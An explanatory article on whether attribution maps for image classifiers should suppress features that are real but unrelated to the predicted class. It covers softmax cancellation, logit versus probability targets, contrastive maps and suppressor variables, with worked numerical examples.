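# Should attribution maps suppress concept features that are irrelevant to the predicted class?

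## What it means for a feature to be real but irrelevant to the class

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "lab coat" or "snorkel". An attribution map scores each region of the picture, or each feature inside the network, by how much it contributed to the network's output. Researchers usually draw the map as a heatmap over the picture, and people use it to check whether the model relied on the object or on something beside it. Networks detect many things that don't belong to any one class, such as faces, printed text and coloured backgrounds. Researchers disagree about whether the map should suppress these features.

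In *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating*, Šula, Lukasiewicz and Menzat (2026) describe a feature that responds to the faces of both people and animals. It is feature 10968 in layer 6 of a version of CLIP, a model that learns from pairs of images and captions. They studied the model on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their method raises or lowers the attribution of each image patch according to the features active there. It lowered the attribution of faces in pictures that the model had labelled lab coat, snorkel, komondor (a Hungarian sheepdog) and badger. They defend this result by arguing that a generic face detector cannot distinguish one dog breed from another, and that human faces are irrelevant to lab coats and snorkels.

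The faces are in the pictures, and the network detects them. The meaning of "irrelevant" is much less clear here, and the argument about dog breeds differs from the one about lab coats.

### From a picture to a prediction

The model here is a vision transformer. It cuts a picture into square patches, turns each patch into a list of 768 numbers, and passes the lists through twelve layers in which the patches exchange information. These internal numbers are the model's activations. At the end, a single list represents the whole picture. To score a class, the model multiplies each entry in this list by the matching entry in a list for that class and adds up the products. The total is the class's raw score, or logit. An ordinary classifier learns the class lists as weights during training, while CLIP produces them by running the class names through a text encoder.

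A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. With z for the logits, the probability of class c is

p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

so that logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Every probability depends on all the logits, which means that a class can gain in logit and gain nothing in probability if its rivals rise by the same amount.

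Most attribution methods explain the logit. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the usual target as the difference between the class's score on the picture and its score on a reference, such as an all-zero or blurred image. The method divides that difference among the parts of the input. They argue that every method depends on assumptions, since someone has to choose the reference and decide what it means for a part to be "absent". These choices affect the explanations, and they cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

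Scores for patches show where the evidence lies. To find out what the evidence is, researchers need features that a person can name, and single units in a network rarely qualify, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that tries to separate them. Its encoder expands an activation vector x into a much longer list of features f, none of them negative, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ from that list. Training minimises

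‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ|f|,

where the first term rewards accurate rebuilding and the second, weighted by α, pushes most features to zero. Each feature then corresponds to one direction in the model's activations. For the CLIP model the SAE expands 768 numbers into 49,152 features. "Sparse" is relative: in layer 6, where the face feature sits, Šula, Lukasiewicz and Menzat report an average of 1,718 active features per patch, about 3.5 per cent of the total.

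An SAE learns its features without concept labels. People name each feature afterwards by looking at the patches where it is most active, and the name can mislead. Transformer layers mix information across the whole image, so the patch where a feature fires may only appear alongside what activated it. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found that a feature that seemed to detect an open mouth also depended on eyes and a nose. Other features respond to edges or colour transitions and have no obvious name.

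### Four meanings of "irrelevant"

A feature may be irrelevant because it has no connection with the class in the data, so knowing whether it is present does not help predict the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) uses this meaning and criticizes several popular attribution methods for giving importance to variables with no statistical association with the label. Trained networks do carry such features. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), networks learned to classify one attribute of an image while other attributes varied independently of the label. Training weakened the unneeded attributes, but the researchers could still decode them from the activations at better than chance. Detecting a feature in a network's activations is therefore poor evidence that it is relevant to the class.

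In another sense, which depends only on the model, a feature is irrelevant if it leaves the class's logit unchanged. A researcher can check this by ablation, which means removing the feature from the computation and running the model again. The data alone can't show whether a feature is irrelevant in this sense, because a model may ignore a useful cue or use a useless one. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither the model nor the data is the right standard in general. Different choices worked better in their two worked cases, credit risk and biological discovery.

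A feature can also raise the logits of the predicted class and its rivals equally. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu et al., 2025) gives the example of two blue birds, the blue grosbeak and the grandala. The blue body raises both logits, and ordinary attribution maps for the two classes are nearly identical, although the birds differ mainly in the wings. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao et al., 2025) presents a classifier whose logits are exact sums of contributions from concepts, which makes shared contributions visible. When the classifier mistook a basketball picture for volleyball, the concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both logits, and only a few other concepts contributed to just one.

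Finally, someone may think the feature should not matter. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviews research on unwanted correlations and finds that few papers relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it had nothing to do with the task, because it would fail on new data, because a human would not use it, or because using it would do harm. One example is a pneumonia detector that learned to spot the metal token technicians place on a patient before an X-ray. The token's position and the rate of disease both varied between hospitals, so the token was correlated with the label in the data. The model used it to predict disease, but no doctor would accept it as a sign of pneumonia.

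An invented example shows how far the meanings can differ. Suppose a classifier has only three classes, and the face feature changes the logits of one photograph as follows.

| Class | Logit without the face feature | Logit with it |
|---|---|---|
| Lab coat | 9 | 11 |
| Apron | 8 | 10 |
| Odometer | 3 | 3 |

People wear lab coats, so in a collection of photographs a face makes the label "lab coat" more likely, and the face feature is relevant in the data. It is also relevant to the "lab coat" logit, which it raises by 2. But it doesn't help distinguish a lab coat from an apron, and it raises the probability of "lab coat" only from 73.0 to 73.1 per cent. It increases the lead of "lab coat" over "odometer" by the full 2 points. Someone who wants a garment detector may say that a face should not count, whatever the numbers are.

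The argument about the komondor is that rival breeds have faces too. The argument about the lab coat looks more like a judgement of what ought to count. *Feature-Gradient Attribution* (2025), Šula's project page, describes faces as concepts that occur together with clothing classes but "lack causal relevance". Faces are irrelevant to what makes a garment a lab coat, but whether they affect the model's answer "lab coat" is an empirical question, and some evidence suggests they do. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026), the thesis behind the method, reports that face features made negative contributions to classes such as academic gown. If that estimate is right, the faces lowered the logit, and the model was using them as evidence against the class just as it uses other features as evidence for it.

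### What a map is for, and what suppression changes

Much of the disagreement comes from reading one heatmap as the answer to three different questions.

- What did the model detect? A map of where the face feature is active answers this, and in the invented case it should show the face.
- What raised this class's score? The face again belongs in the map, with a contribution of 2.
- Why did this class win over another? Here the answer depends on the rival. The face contributes nothing to the choice of lab coat over apron and 2 points to the choice of lab coat over odometer.

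Zhang and colleagues think that ordinary maps use a sound method but explain the wrong quantity. Their contrastive attribution keeps the existing method and changes its target from the predicted class's logit to the difference between that logit and a rival class's logit, which is scaled by an adjustable weight. Features that support both classes then fade because their contribution to the rival's logit is subtracted. This is more limited than deciding that faces are generic and dimming them in every map, whatever the rival.

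Both are forms of suppression in the sense used here: they lower a feature's weight in the map without changing the model. Researchers also use the word for an intervention on the model itself. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that turning down a "blondeness" feature inside CLIP improved its classification of gender in a set of face photographs. This intervention changed the model's computation, and therefore its predictions. Dimming the same feature in a heatmap would have left the model just as dependent on hair colour and made that dependence harder for a reader to notice.

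### The masking test

Faithfulness is the degree to which a map matches what the model used. It can't be observed directly, so researchers test it by masking parts of the picture. In the version Šula describes, called pixel flipping, the tester ranks the patches by attribution and replaces them one by one with the picture's average value, starting with the highest-ranked. After each replacement, the tester runs the model again and records the score of the class it originally predicted. If the map ranked the important patches first, the score falls early and the area under the curve of scores is small.

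The test has known weaknesses. It masks patches cumulatively, starting with the highest-ranked, so it masks the lowest-ranked tenth only after all the others and provides little information about those patches. Each mask also removes everything in its patch, such as a collar along with a chin. Finally, an image full of blank squares is unlike the training images, so part of the drop in the score may come from how unusual the image looks.

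Whether suppression looks right depends heavily on which score the tester records. In the invented example, masking the face lowers the "lab coat" logit by 2 points but barely changes the probability, so a map that hides the face will score worse if the tester records logits and hardly any worse if the tester records probabilities. Zhang and colleagues go further and subtract the fall in the nearest rival's probability from the fall in the predicted class's, which favors maps that leave out shared evidence. Each of these tests presupposes a view of what a map is for, so a good result on one of them cannot settle whether suppression is right in general.

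### Clutter or evidence

Supporters of suppression argue that someone looking at the map of a blue grosbeak wants to know why the model chose that species, so a map that would serve equally well for the grandala does not help. In their view, generic features may well have raised the logit, but showing them distracts from the few details that decided the prediction.

The opposing view is that a map should show every feature that moved the score, because leaving one out misrepresents the model's computation. The features that look least relevant to a person are often the ones an auditor most needs to see. Researchers found the pneumonia detector's fault by examining heatmaps that highlighted the metal token. A rule that dimmed hospital equipment as irrelevant to disease would have obscured that evidence.

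In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs after stamping a translucent watermark on some of the photographs. In one training set the watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, and in another on half of each. Five attribution methods gave the watermark high importance in both cases, and even for networks that had never seen one in training. That supports the complaint about clutter, since the maps were largely picking out whatever was visually striking. But the networks trained on the uneven set had learned to rely on the watermark. Their score on a standard measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the class. Suppressing the watermark would remove a distraction from the maps of networks trained on the even set, but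 it would hide a serious fault in those trained on the uneven set. Because the maps look so alike, anyone applying such a rule would need evidence from outside the map to know which kind of network they had.

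## The mathematical case: evidence shared by all classes cancels out

Whether to dim a watermark depends on what the network learned and on what someone thinks should count as evidence. One argument for suppression avoids both questions because it starts from a property of softmax, which cancels evidence shared equally by every class. A map of a single logit still shows that evidence.

### Adding the same function to every logit

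Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, take a classifier and add one extra function, g(x), to all of its logits. The function turns the picture x into a single number, which may differ from picture to picture. It could be the average brightness, say, or the number of faces. The probability of class c becomes

exp(z_c + g(x)) / Σ_j exp(z_j + g(x)) = exp(g(x)) · exp(z_c) / [exp(g(x)) · Σ_j exp(z_j)] = p(c).

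The factor exp(g(x)) multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The altered classifier gives the same probabilities as the original on every possible picture and has the same training loss.

The attribution maps of the two classifiers can still look entirely different. Many attribution methods use a gradient, which gives the rate at which a score changes with each pixel or activation. The gradient of the altered logit is ∇z_c + ∇g, and since g is arbitrary, ∇g can be large enough to hide whatever the original map showed. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

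Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, reach the same point by differentiating the softmax. For an activation a inside the network,

∂p(c)/∂a = p(c) · [∂z_c/∂a − Σ_j p(j) · ∂z_j/∂a].

If an activation a raises every logit at the same rate K, the bracket is K − K = 0 for any K. Two activations that each do this, at different rates K₁ and K₂, are equally useless for telling classes apart, but one may be far brighter than the other in a map of the logit. Two training runs could even produce networks that have the same outputs around a given picture but differ in which activation is brighter.

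A defender of logit maps can reply that the map is correct about the logit. If g measures brightness, then brightness did raise the score. Lerma and Lucas answer that the probabilities are the intended output, because training optimises a loss defined on them. Even the standard loss function that accepts logits applies a softmax internally. Nothing in training fixes the common level of the logits, so it can be far from zero. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, an early language model, the raw logit for a target word is around −100. Some attribution methods divide the target number exactly among the inputs. When applied to that logit, they mostly divide up an offset that doesn't affect the prediction.

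### A heatmap that moved to the corner

In a later paper, *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), Lerma and Lucas altered a real network in this way: VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They summed, across all channels, the activations at the top-left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. Then they ran Grad-CAM, a popular method that builds a heatmap from a late layer's activations and the gradients of a class's score.

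On a picture of a soccer ball, the original network's logit map highlighted the ball, but the altered network's map highlighted the upper-left corner. The altered network's map also highlighted that corner for the class "maze", where the other maps picked out the lines painted on the grass, and on a picture of a dog. The alteration changed neither the classifier's outputs nor the Grad-CAM maps that used probabilities instead of logits.

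Further training would not repair the altered network, because the loss doesn't depend on the added term and so gives no gradient for removing it. Lerma and Lucas point out that someone could upload such a model to a public repository, and no test of its predictions would reveal the change. But they built the term by hand and showed a few pictures, so the experiment establishes that the failure is possible but not how often ordinary training produces anything like it.

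Some evidence suggests that trained networks put information about the picture into the part of the logits that cancels, even when nobody has modified them to do so. Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, trained a second network to reconstruct photographs from an ImageNet classifier's logits. For a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples (pictures with tiny changes designed to fool it), adding a constant to all the logits mainly changed the reconstruction's contrast and sharpness. Brightening the original photographs also shifted that classifier's logits together. Softmax discards such shifts, so training did not reward the network for encoding contrast there. The effect was much weaker in a classifier trained in the ordinary, more common way.

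### Three targets that remove shared evidence

The remedy is to attribute some other quantity, one in which g cancels. The simplest is the difference between the logits of the predicted class c and a rival r:

z_c − z_r, with gradient ∇z_c − ∇z_r.

Adding g to both logits does not change their difference. This difference is the logarithm of the odds between the two classes, because both probabilities have the same denominator and so p(c)/p(r) = exp(z_c − z_r). Finer-CAM's contrastive attribution uses a weighted version of this difference as its target.

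Researchers who study language models use the same idea, with the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) as the classes. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, traces a prediction from the output logits back through a model's features to the prompt. When pruning the resulting graph, the method weights each logit by its token's probability. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) implements the method and lets users start from any function of the logits, such as the difference between two tokens' logits.

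Another target compares the class with the average of all n classes:

z_c − (1/n) Σ_j z_j, with gradient ∇z_c − (1/n) Σ_j ∇z_j.

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early paper on the attribution method DeepLIFT, applies this idea to the last layer's weights. It subtracts the mean of a unit's weights to all classes from its weight to each class, so a unit that feeds every class equally scores zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) makes the same correction to the contributions themselves, and *Every Component Is a Lookup* uses the centred logit to remove GPT-2's offset.

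The remaining target is the logarithm of the class's probability. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log p(c) = z_c − log Σ_j exp(z_j).

To differentiate the last term, divide the derivative of the sum by the sum itself. The result is Σ_j exp(z_j) ∇z_j / Σ_k exp(z_k), which is Σ_j p(j) ∇z_j, and therefore

∇ log p(c) = ∇z_c − Σ_j p(j) ∇z_j.

The gradient of a class's log-probability under softmax is the gradient of that class's logit minus the probability-weighted average of all classes' logit gradients. Adding the same function g to every logit adds ∇g to both terms, since the probabilities sum to one, so ∇g cancels.

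Each of the three gradients is a weighted average of the gradients of the class's lead over other classes. The logit difference puts all the weight on one rival, the centred logit gives every class a weight of 1/n, and the log-probability weights each class by its predicted probability. The choice of target therefore determines which rivals count, and this matters a great deal when there are many classes. Suppose that a classifier has 1,000 classes, of which 100 are dog breeds, and that a dog face adds 3.0 to each breed's logit and 0.2 to each of the others. The average increase is 0.48, so the face contributes 2.52 to a breed's centred logit. If nearly all the probability lies on dog breeds, the same face contributes almost nothing to the breed's log-probability.

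The log-probability also has a drawback. As p(c) approaches 1, the weighted average approaches ∇z_c and the whole gradient shrinks towards zero. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a paper on tracing a language model's outputs to its training data, shows that the shrinkage comes from a factor of 1 − p(c). Its alternative is the log-odds, log[p(c)/(1 − p(c))], whose gradient with respect to the logits does not fade. For a single heatmap the factor may hardly matter, because it scales every activation equally. Similarly, Grad-CAM maps for the probability and the log-probability were almost indistinguishable in Lerma and Lucas's preliminary tests, because the two gradients differ only by the factor p(c). The maps did differ for a method that adds up gradients along a path from a reference picture, because p(c) changes along the path.

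Probabilities also saturate. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* illustrates this with an output that maps the sum of two inputs to a value between 0 and 1. The output is 0.5 when both inputs are at their reference value of zero. If one input is 50 and the other is zero, the output is nearly 1, and the first input receives all the credit for the gain of 0.5. If both are 100, the output is still nearly 1, so they share the same gain and the first input receives half as much credit as before, although its value has doubled.

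For such reasons, Lerma and Lucas allow logits for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients, though they generally prefer probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also supports using logits. It tests attribution on networks with a planted trigger, a pattern that makes the network predict a chosen class. Maps of logits located the trigger better than maps of probabilities, although the gap narrowed as the number of classes grew. But such a trigger favours one class by design, so the result shows little about how either kind of map treats evidence that classes share.

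A gradient can still be unreliable after g cancels. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a tiny, high-frequency oscillation to the loss barely changes its value but greatly changes its gradient. The log-probability is the negative of the loss, so its gradient can be changed in the same way.

### A basenji, a wolfhound and a lab coat

A hypothetical classifier with three classes illustrates the effect of the targets. Three features contribute to its logits for a photograph of a basenji, a small dog with pointed ears.

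| Feature | Basenji | Irish wolfhound | Lab coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog face | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Pointed ears | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Grass | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Logit | 4.8 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Probability | 0.870 | 0.118 | 0.012 |

A map of the basenji logit would give the dog face 3.0 of the 4.8 points, or 62.5 per cent. But adding 10 to all three logits would lower the face's share to about 20 per cent without changing any of the probabilities.

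The next table shows each feature's contribution under the different targets. The log-probability is not a sum of contributions, so its column shows a gradient estimate, which is the feature's contribution to the basenji logit minus the probability-weighted average of its contributions to all three logits.

| Feature | Basenji logit | Lead over wolfhound | Lead over lab coat | Logit minus mean | Log-probability (estimate) |
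|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog face | 3.0 | 0 | 2.8 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Pointed ears | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.17 | 0.25 |
| Grass | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dog face contributes 2.8 of the 4.3 points by which basenji leads lab coat, but nothing to basenji's lead over the wolfhound. The ears supply that entire 2.0-point lead. They raise the basenji logit by 1.5 and lower the wolfhound logit by 0.5, and a map of the basenji logit leaves out the second effect. The logit map therefore overstates the face's contribution to the choice of breed and understates that of the ears. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) acknowledges a related gap in a method for language models. The method stops at the logit, so it misses components that work by suppressing an answer.

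Ablation gives a different view of the same features. Here each one is removed in turn from all three logits.

| Feature removed | Basenji | Irish wolfhound | Lab coat | Odds of basenji against wolfhound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.870 | 0.118 | 0.012 | 7.39 |
| Dog face | 0.736 | 0.100 | 0.164 | 7.39 |
| Pointed ears | 0.485 | 0.485 | 0.030 | 1.00 |
| Grass | 0.870 | 0.118 | 0.012 | 7.39 |

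Removing the dog face lowers the probability of basenji from 0.870 to 0.736 but leaves its odds against the wolfhound unchanged. The lost probability goes to the lab coat, which overtakes the wolfhound as the nearest rival. As with the apron and the odometer earlier, a feature is irrelevant only relative to the classes chosen for comparison. The grass is the only feature that cancels against every class, so it is the only one that the mathematics alone justifies suppressing in any comparison.

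In the same example, the gradient of the log-probability underestimates the effect of the face. It gives an estimated effect of 0.03, but removing the face lowers the log-probability by 0.17, about five times as much. The gradient describes small changes, and while the face is present, the lab coat has only about 1 per cent of the probability and so almost no weight in the average. A map built on that gradient would nearly hide the face, even though removing it lowers the basenji's probability by 13 percentage points.

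This argument assumes that contributions add up. Grass in a real photograph might also affect how strongly the network responds to the ears, and because of such interactions a model can depend on an input unrelated to the class. The cancellation applies only to what a feature adds to the final logits, and the feature's other effects need separate tests.

### What a logit may mean on its own

If logit gradients can be arbitrary, it is odd that they so often pick out the object in a picture. Srinivas and Fleuret propose an explanation. A classifier's logits can also serve as a rough model of the pictures themselves. Define the density of picture x together with class c as

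p(x, c) = exp(z_c(x)) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the densities sum to one over all pictures and classes. Applying Bayes' rule to this definition gives back the ordinary softmax. If all classes are equally common, a high logit then means that x looks like a typical member of class c, and the logit's gradient shows which changes would make it look more typical. Adding g(x) makes a picture more or less typical of all classes at once, without favouring any of them.

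They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. They trained one network normally, one with a penalty that brought this implied density closer to the real distribution of pictures, and one with a penalty that drove it further away. A fourth network had a penalty on large gradients, which also improved the implied density. They used each network's logit gradients to pick out the least relevant pixels, replaced those pixels with the picture's mean value, and measured how much accuracy remained.

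The two networks with the improved densities gave the best maps, and the one with the worsened density gave the worst. The order held when gradients from all four networks were used to explain the normally trained network, whose own gradients did worse than those from the improved networks. This counts against reading a logit map as a record of how one particular model separates its classes. The experiment fits the density account well but doesn't prove it, because the improved networks may simply have had smoother gradients.

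Suppose a tester masks some pixels and records the fall in the logit. Under the density reading, that fall is the logarithm of the ratio of how typical the original picture was of its class to how typical the masked one is. The tester has measured whether the picture still looks like a basenji, but not whether the model can still tell a basenji from other classes. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend recording the change in probability, or the change in accuracy over many pictures.

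Scoring a test by logits instead of probabilities can change which map it favours. In the three-class example, removing the face lowers the basenji logit by 3.0 points and removing the ears lowers it by 1.5, so a test scored by logits favours a map that ranks the face first. Removing the ears lowers the basenji probability by 38 percentage points and removing the face lowers it by 13, so a test scored by probability favours a map that ranks the ears first. A test scored by accuracy also favours ranking the ears first, since the answer is still "basenji" without the face but becomes a tie with the wolfhound without the ears. *Every Component Is a Lookup* records probabilities in its masking tests because a target's logit can move in the opposite direction to its probability.

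The density reading also suggests a use for shared evidence. Summing the densities over all classes gives the density of the picture itself, whose logarithm is log Σ_j exp(z_j) minus a constant. Evidence that adds the same amount to every logit raises this logarithm by that amount. In the example, log Σ_j exp(z_j) is 4.94, and it falls to 2.11 without the dog face but only to 4.02 without the ears. Someone who wants to know whether the photograph resembles anything in the training data, rather than which breed it shows, might therefore regard the dog face as the main evidence. However, ordinary classifiers may be poor at judging this resemblance. The normally trained CIFAR-100 network assigned higher densities to pictures with added noise than to the real ones.

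### Independent yes-or-no outputs

Some classifiers have no softmax. A chest X-ray can show several diseases at once, so a network that reads X-rays often gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each. It passes each logit through a sigmoid function,

p(c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_c)),

and the probabilities need not sum to one. No other class appears in the formula, so adding g to every logit changes every answer.

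With sigmoid outputs, the photograph of the basenji would score 0.94 for "Irish wolfhound", and removing the dog face would lower that to 0.45, changing the answer from yes to no. Removing the grass would have a small effect, lowering the score for "basenji" from 0.992 to 0.989. The sigmoid is equivalent to a softmax over two logits, z_c and a fixed zero that stands for "not this class". Evidence shared among diseases or breeds does not change that zero, so it counts in full towards each class's score. Subtracting the mean logit, or a competing class's logit, would therefore remove evidence that affected the classifier's output.

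## Inputs unrelated to the class that the model still needs

Unlike evidence that raises every logit equally, an input unrelated to the class can change a softmax classifier's answer, because the model may need it to interpret another input. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable because the model uses it to suppress noise. This is different from suppressing a feature in an attribution map.

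### Subtracting the noise

Haufe and colleagues described the problem in 2014, in a paper on interpreting linear models of brain recordings. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce it to two inputs. The class z is +1 or −1, equally often, and the model receives

x₁ = z + n and x₂ = n,

where n is noise that is independent of the class. The best model computes x₁ − x₂ = z + n − n = z and is always right. With x₂ alone, a model could only guess. With x₁ alone, it would be right about 63 per cent of the time if the noise followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.

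If z = −1 and n = 3, then x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3. Their contributions are +2 and −3, so the output is −1, which is correct. A map that hides x₂ because it is unrelated to the class shows only the +2, which is evidence for the class, even though the model predicted against it.

| Class z | Noise n | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 3 | +4 | −3 | +1 |
| −1 | 3 | +2 | −3 | −1 |
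| +1 | −3 | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| −1 | −3 | −4 | +3 | −1 |

In the two middle rows, x₁ points to the wrong class, and only x₂ corrects it. But at any given noise level, x₂ contributes the same amount whatever the class, so nobody could work out the class from x₂ alone.

The input x₂ becomes informative once x₁ is known. If x₁ is 2, the noise must be either 1 or 3, and x₂ shows which. *cc-Shapley* (2026) treats this as a case of collider bias, in which two unrelated causes of the same effect become related once the effect is held fixed. Here the class and the noise are the causes, and x₁ is their common effect.

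A hypothetical image classifier has to tell the pale form of a bird from the dark form, and both forms perch equally often in front of the same grey wall. Its inputs include the brightness of the wing, x₁, and the brightness of the wall, x₂. In strong sunlight, a dark wing can be brighter than the average wing, so the classifier can tell that the bird is dark only by comparing the wing with the wall. An attribution map that suppressed the wall as background would leave only a bright wing, which looks like evidence for the pale form.

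*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) gives the same kind of example, in which a model uses the background to correct for the lighting on an object. *Explainable AI needs formalization* adds weather conditions and objects that partly cover the target. The translucent watermark in the cat and dog photographs could also be a suppressor variable when it appears equally often on both animals. Clark and colleagues point out in that watermark study that a network could measure the mark where it covers plain background and subtract it where it covers the animal.

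### Which methods give credit to the noise

The noise in the two inputs need not be identical. Let it have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best linear model then gives x₁ and x₂ weights in the ratio

1 : −c·s₁/s₂,

and x₁ − x₂ is the case where c = 1 and s₁ = s₂. If the noise in x₁ is much larger than the noise in x₂, the suppressor variable can have more than twice the weight of the input that carries the signal. Keeping only the top-ranked inputs therefore does not reliably remove it from a map.

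Wilming and colleagues derived what several attribution methods would assign to x₂ in this setting. The methods that give it credit include the plain gradient; integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a reference input; LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction; and SHAP, which averages an input's effect over different combinations of the other inputs.

x₂ also counts as important under the masking test for faithfulness. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3, deleting x₂ from the model x₁ − x₂ raises the mean squared error from 0 to 9, and deleting x₁ raises it to 10. The two inputs are almost equally important by this measure, so a map that hid x₂ would score worse on the test.

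A few methods give x₂ exactly zero, and all of them use training data statistics as well as the model. The simplest is the Pattern method from Haufe's group, which scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. In the example, the output equals z, so the covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Brain researchers use this method to find where a signal originates. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it because a model often gives weight to places with no relevant activity only to cancel noise.

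PatternNet and PatternAttribution extend the idea to neural networks. They estimate how much of each input is signal by multiplying the input's covariance with the class by the model's output. When z = −1 and n = 3, the estimate is −1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. This map also leaves out x₂, but it isn't misleading, because it replaces the raw +2 for x₁ with −1. Lowering the weight of x₂ in an ordinary map would leave the +2 unchanged. However, the corrected map no longer shows how the model got from the inputs 2 and 3 to its answer.

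### Tests on pictures with known answers

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) tested the methods on 100 generated datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels, in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. The class signal consisted of blobs in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor, whose strength varied independently of the class, consisted of blobs in the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner therefore contained no information about the class, but a model could use it to remove the distractor from the upper left, where signal and distractor overlapped. Random noise covered the whole image.

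They trained linear classifiers and compared each method's map with the pixels that carried the signal. Their main score is the probability that a map ranks a randomly chosen signal pixel above a randomly chosen other pixel, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even with the strongest signal, when the classifiers were almost always right, the median scores of LIME and of two methods that shuffle one input at a time levelled off at around 0.6. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network, did moderately well. Pattern, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and a related measure called FIRM scored close to 1.

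In the example maps, all methods except the Pattern family, FIRM and simple correlation assigned substantial importance to the upper right corner. LRP and the shuffling methods assigned it much more importance than the lower left corner, which held signal without the distractor. When the researchers removed the lower left blob, the classifier had to rely more on the upper right corner, and the methods were less able to exclude it. We would expect this if the maps track how the model uses its inputs.

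*XAI-TRIS* extended the tests to non-linear problems. Each of its datasets has 40,000 pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, containing T-shaped and L-shaped blocks. In the simplest problem, the class depends on whether the shape is a T or an L. In the other problems, the shapes multiply the background instead of adding to it, move and rotate, or determine the class only in combination. The backgrounds are independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs from ImageNet. Smoothing makes nearby pixels similar, so a background pixel beside a shape provides information about the noise under the shape, which makes that pixel a suppressor variable.

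The networks seem to have exploited this, judging by their accuracy. In the simplest problem, a linear model classified 89.7 per cent of the pictures correctly on independent noise, with a signal weight of 0.03. On smoothed noise it classified 100 per cent correctly, even with a lower signal weight of 0.02. The other two architectures, a fully connected network and a convolutional one, showed the same pattern.

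Clark and colleagues tested sixteen attribution methods on these models. One of their scores is the share of a map's total importance that lies inside the shapes. The maps usually scored worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise, and the difference was clearest when the shapes could move and rotate. No method was best in every case. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear problem but lost their advantage on most of the others.

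These scores count any importance outside the shapes as an error, so a map that accurately showed a network using the background would score lower for it. On two of the problems with smoothed noise, a simple edge detector outscored nearly all the attribution methods, although it ignores the network. The benchmark measures how well a map finds the shapes, not what the network did with the pixels. The scoring also discards plus and minus signs, so it can't distinguish inputs that support the class from inputs that the model subtracts.

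### Attempts to remove suppressor variables from maps

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) adapts the Pattern method to individual predictions of non-linear models. The adapted method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear model around the picture being explained, as LIME does. It then measures how each input varies with the linear model's output across training pictures, giving the most weight to those most similar to the picture being explained.

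They illustrate it with three inputs,

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d,

where the class is the sign of s₁·s₂ and d is noise. The best model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁·s₂. Differentiating this product gives the three inputs the weights s₂, s₁ and s₁ − s₂. An ordinary local explanation therefore credits x₃ unless s₁ and s₂ happen to be equal. The covariance of x₃ with the local output is proportional to s₂ − s₁ + (s₁ − s₂), which is always zero, so PatternLocal gives x₃ no credit.

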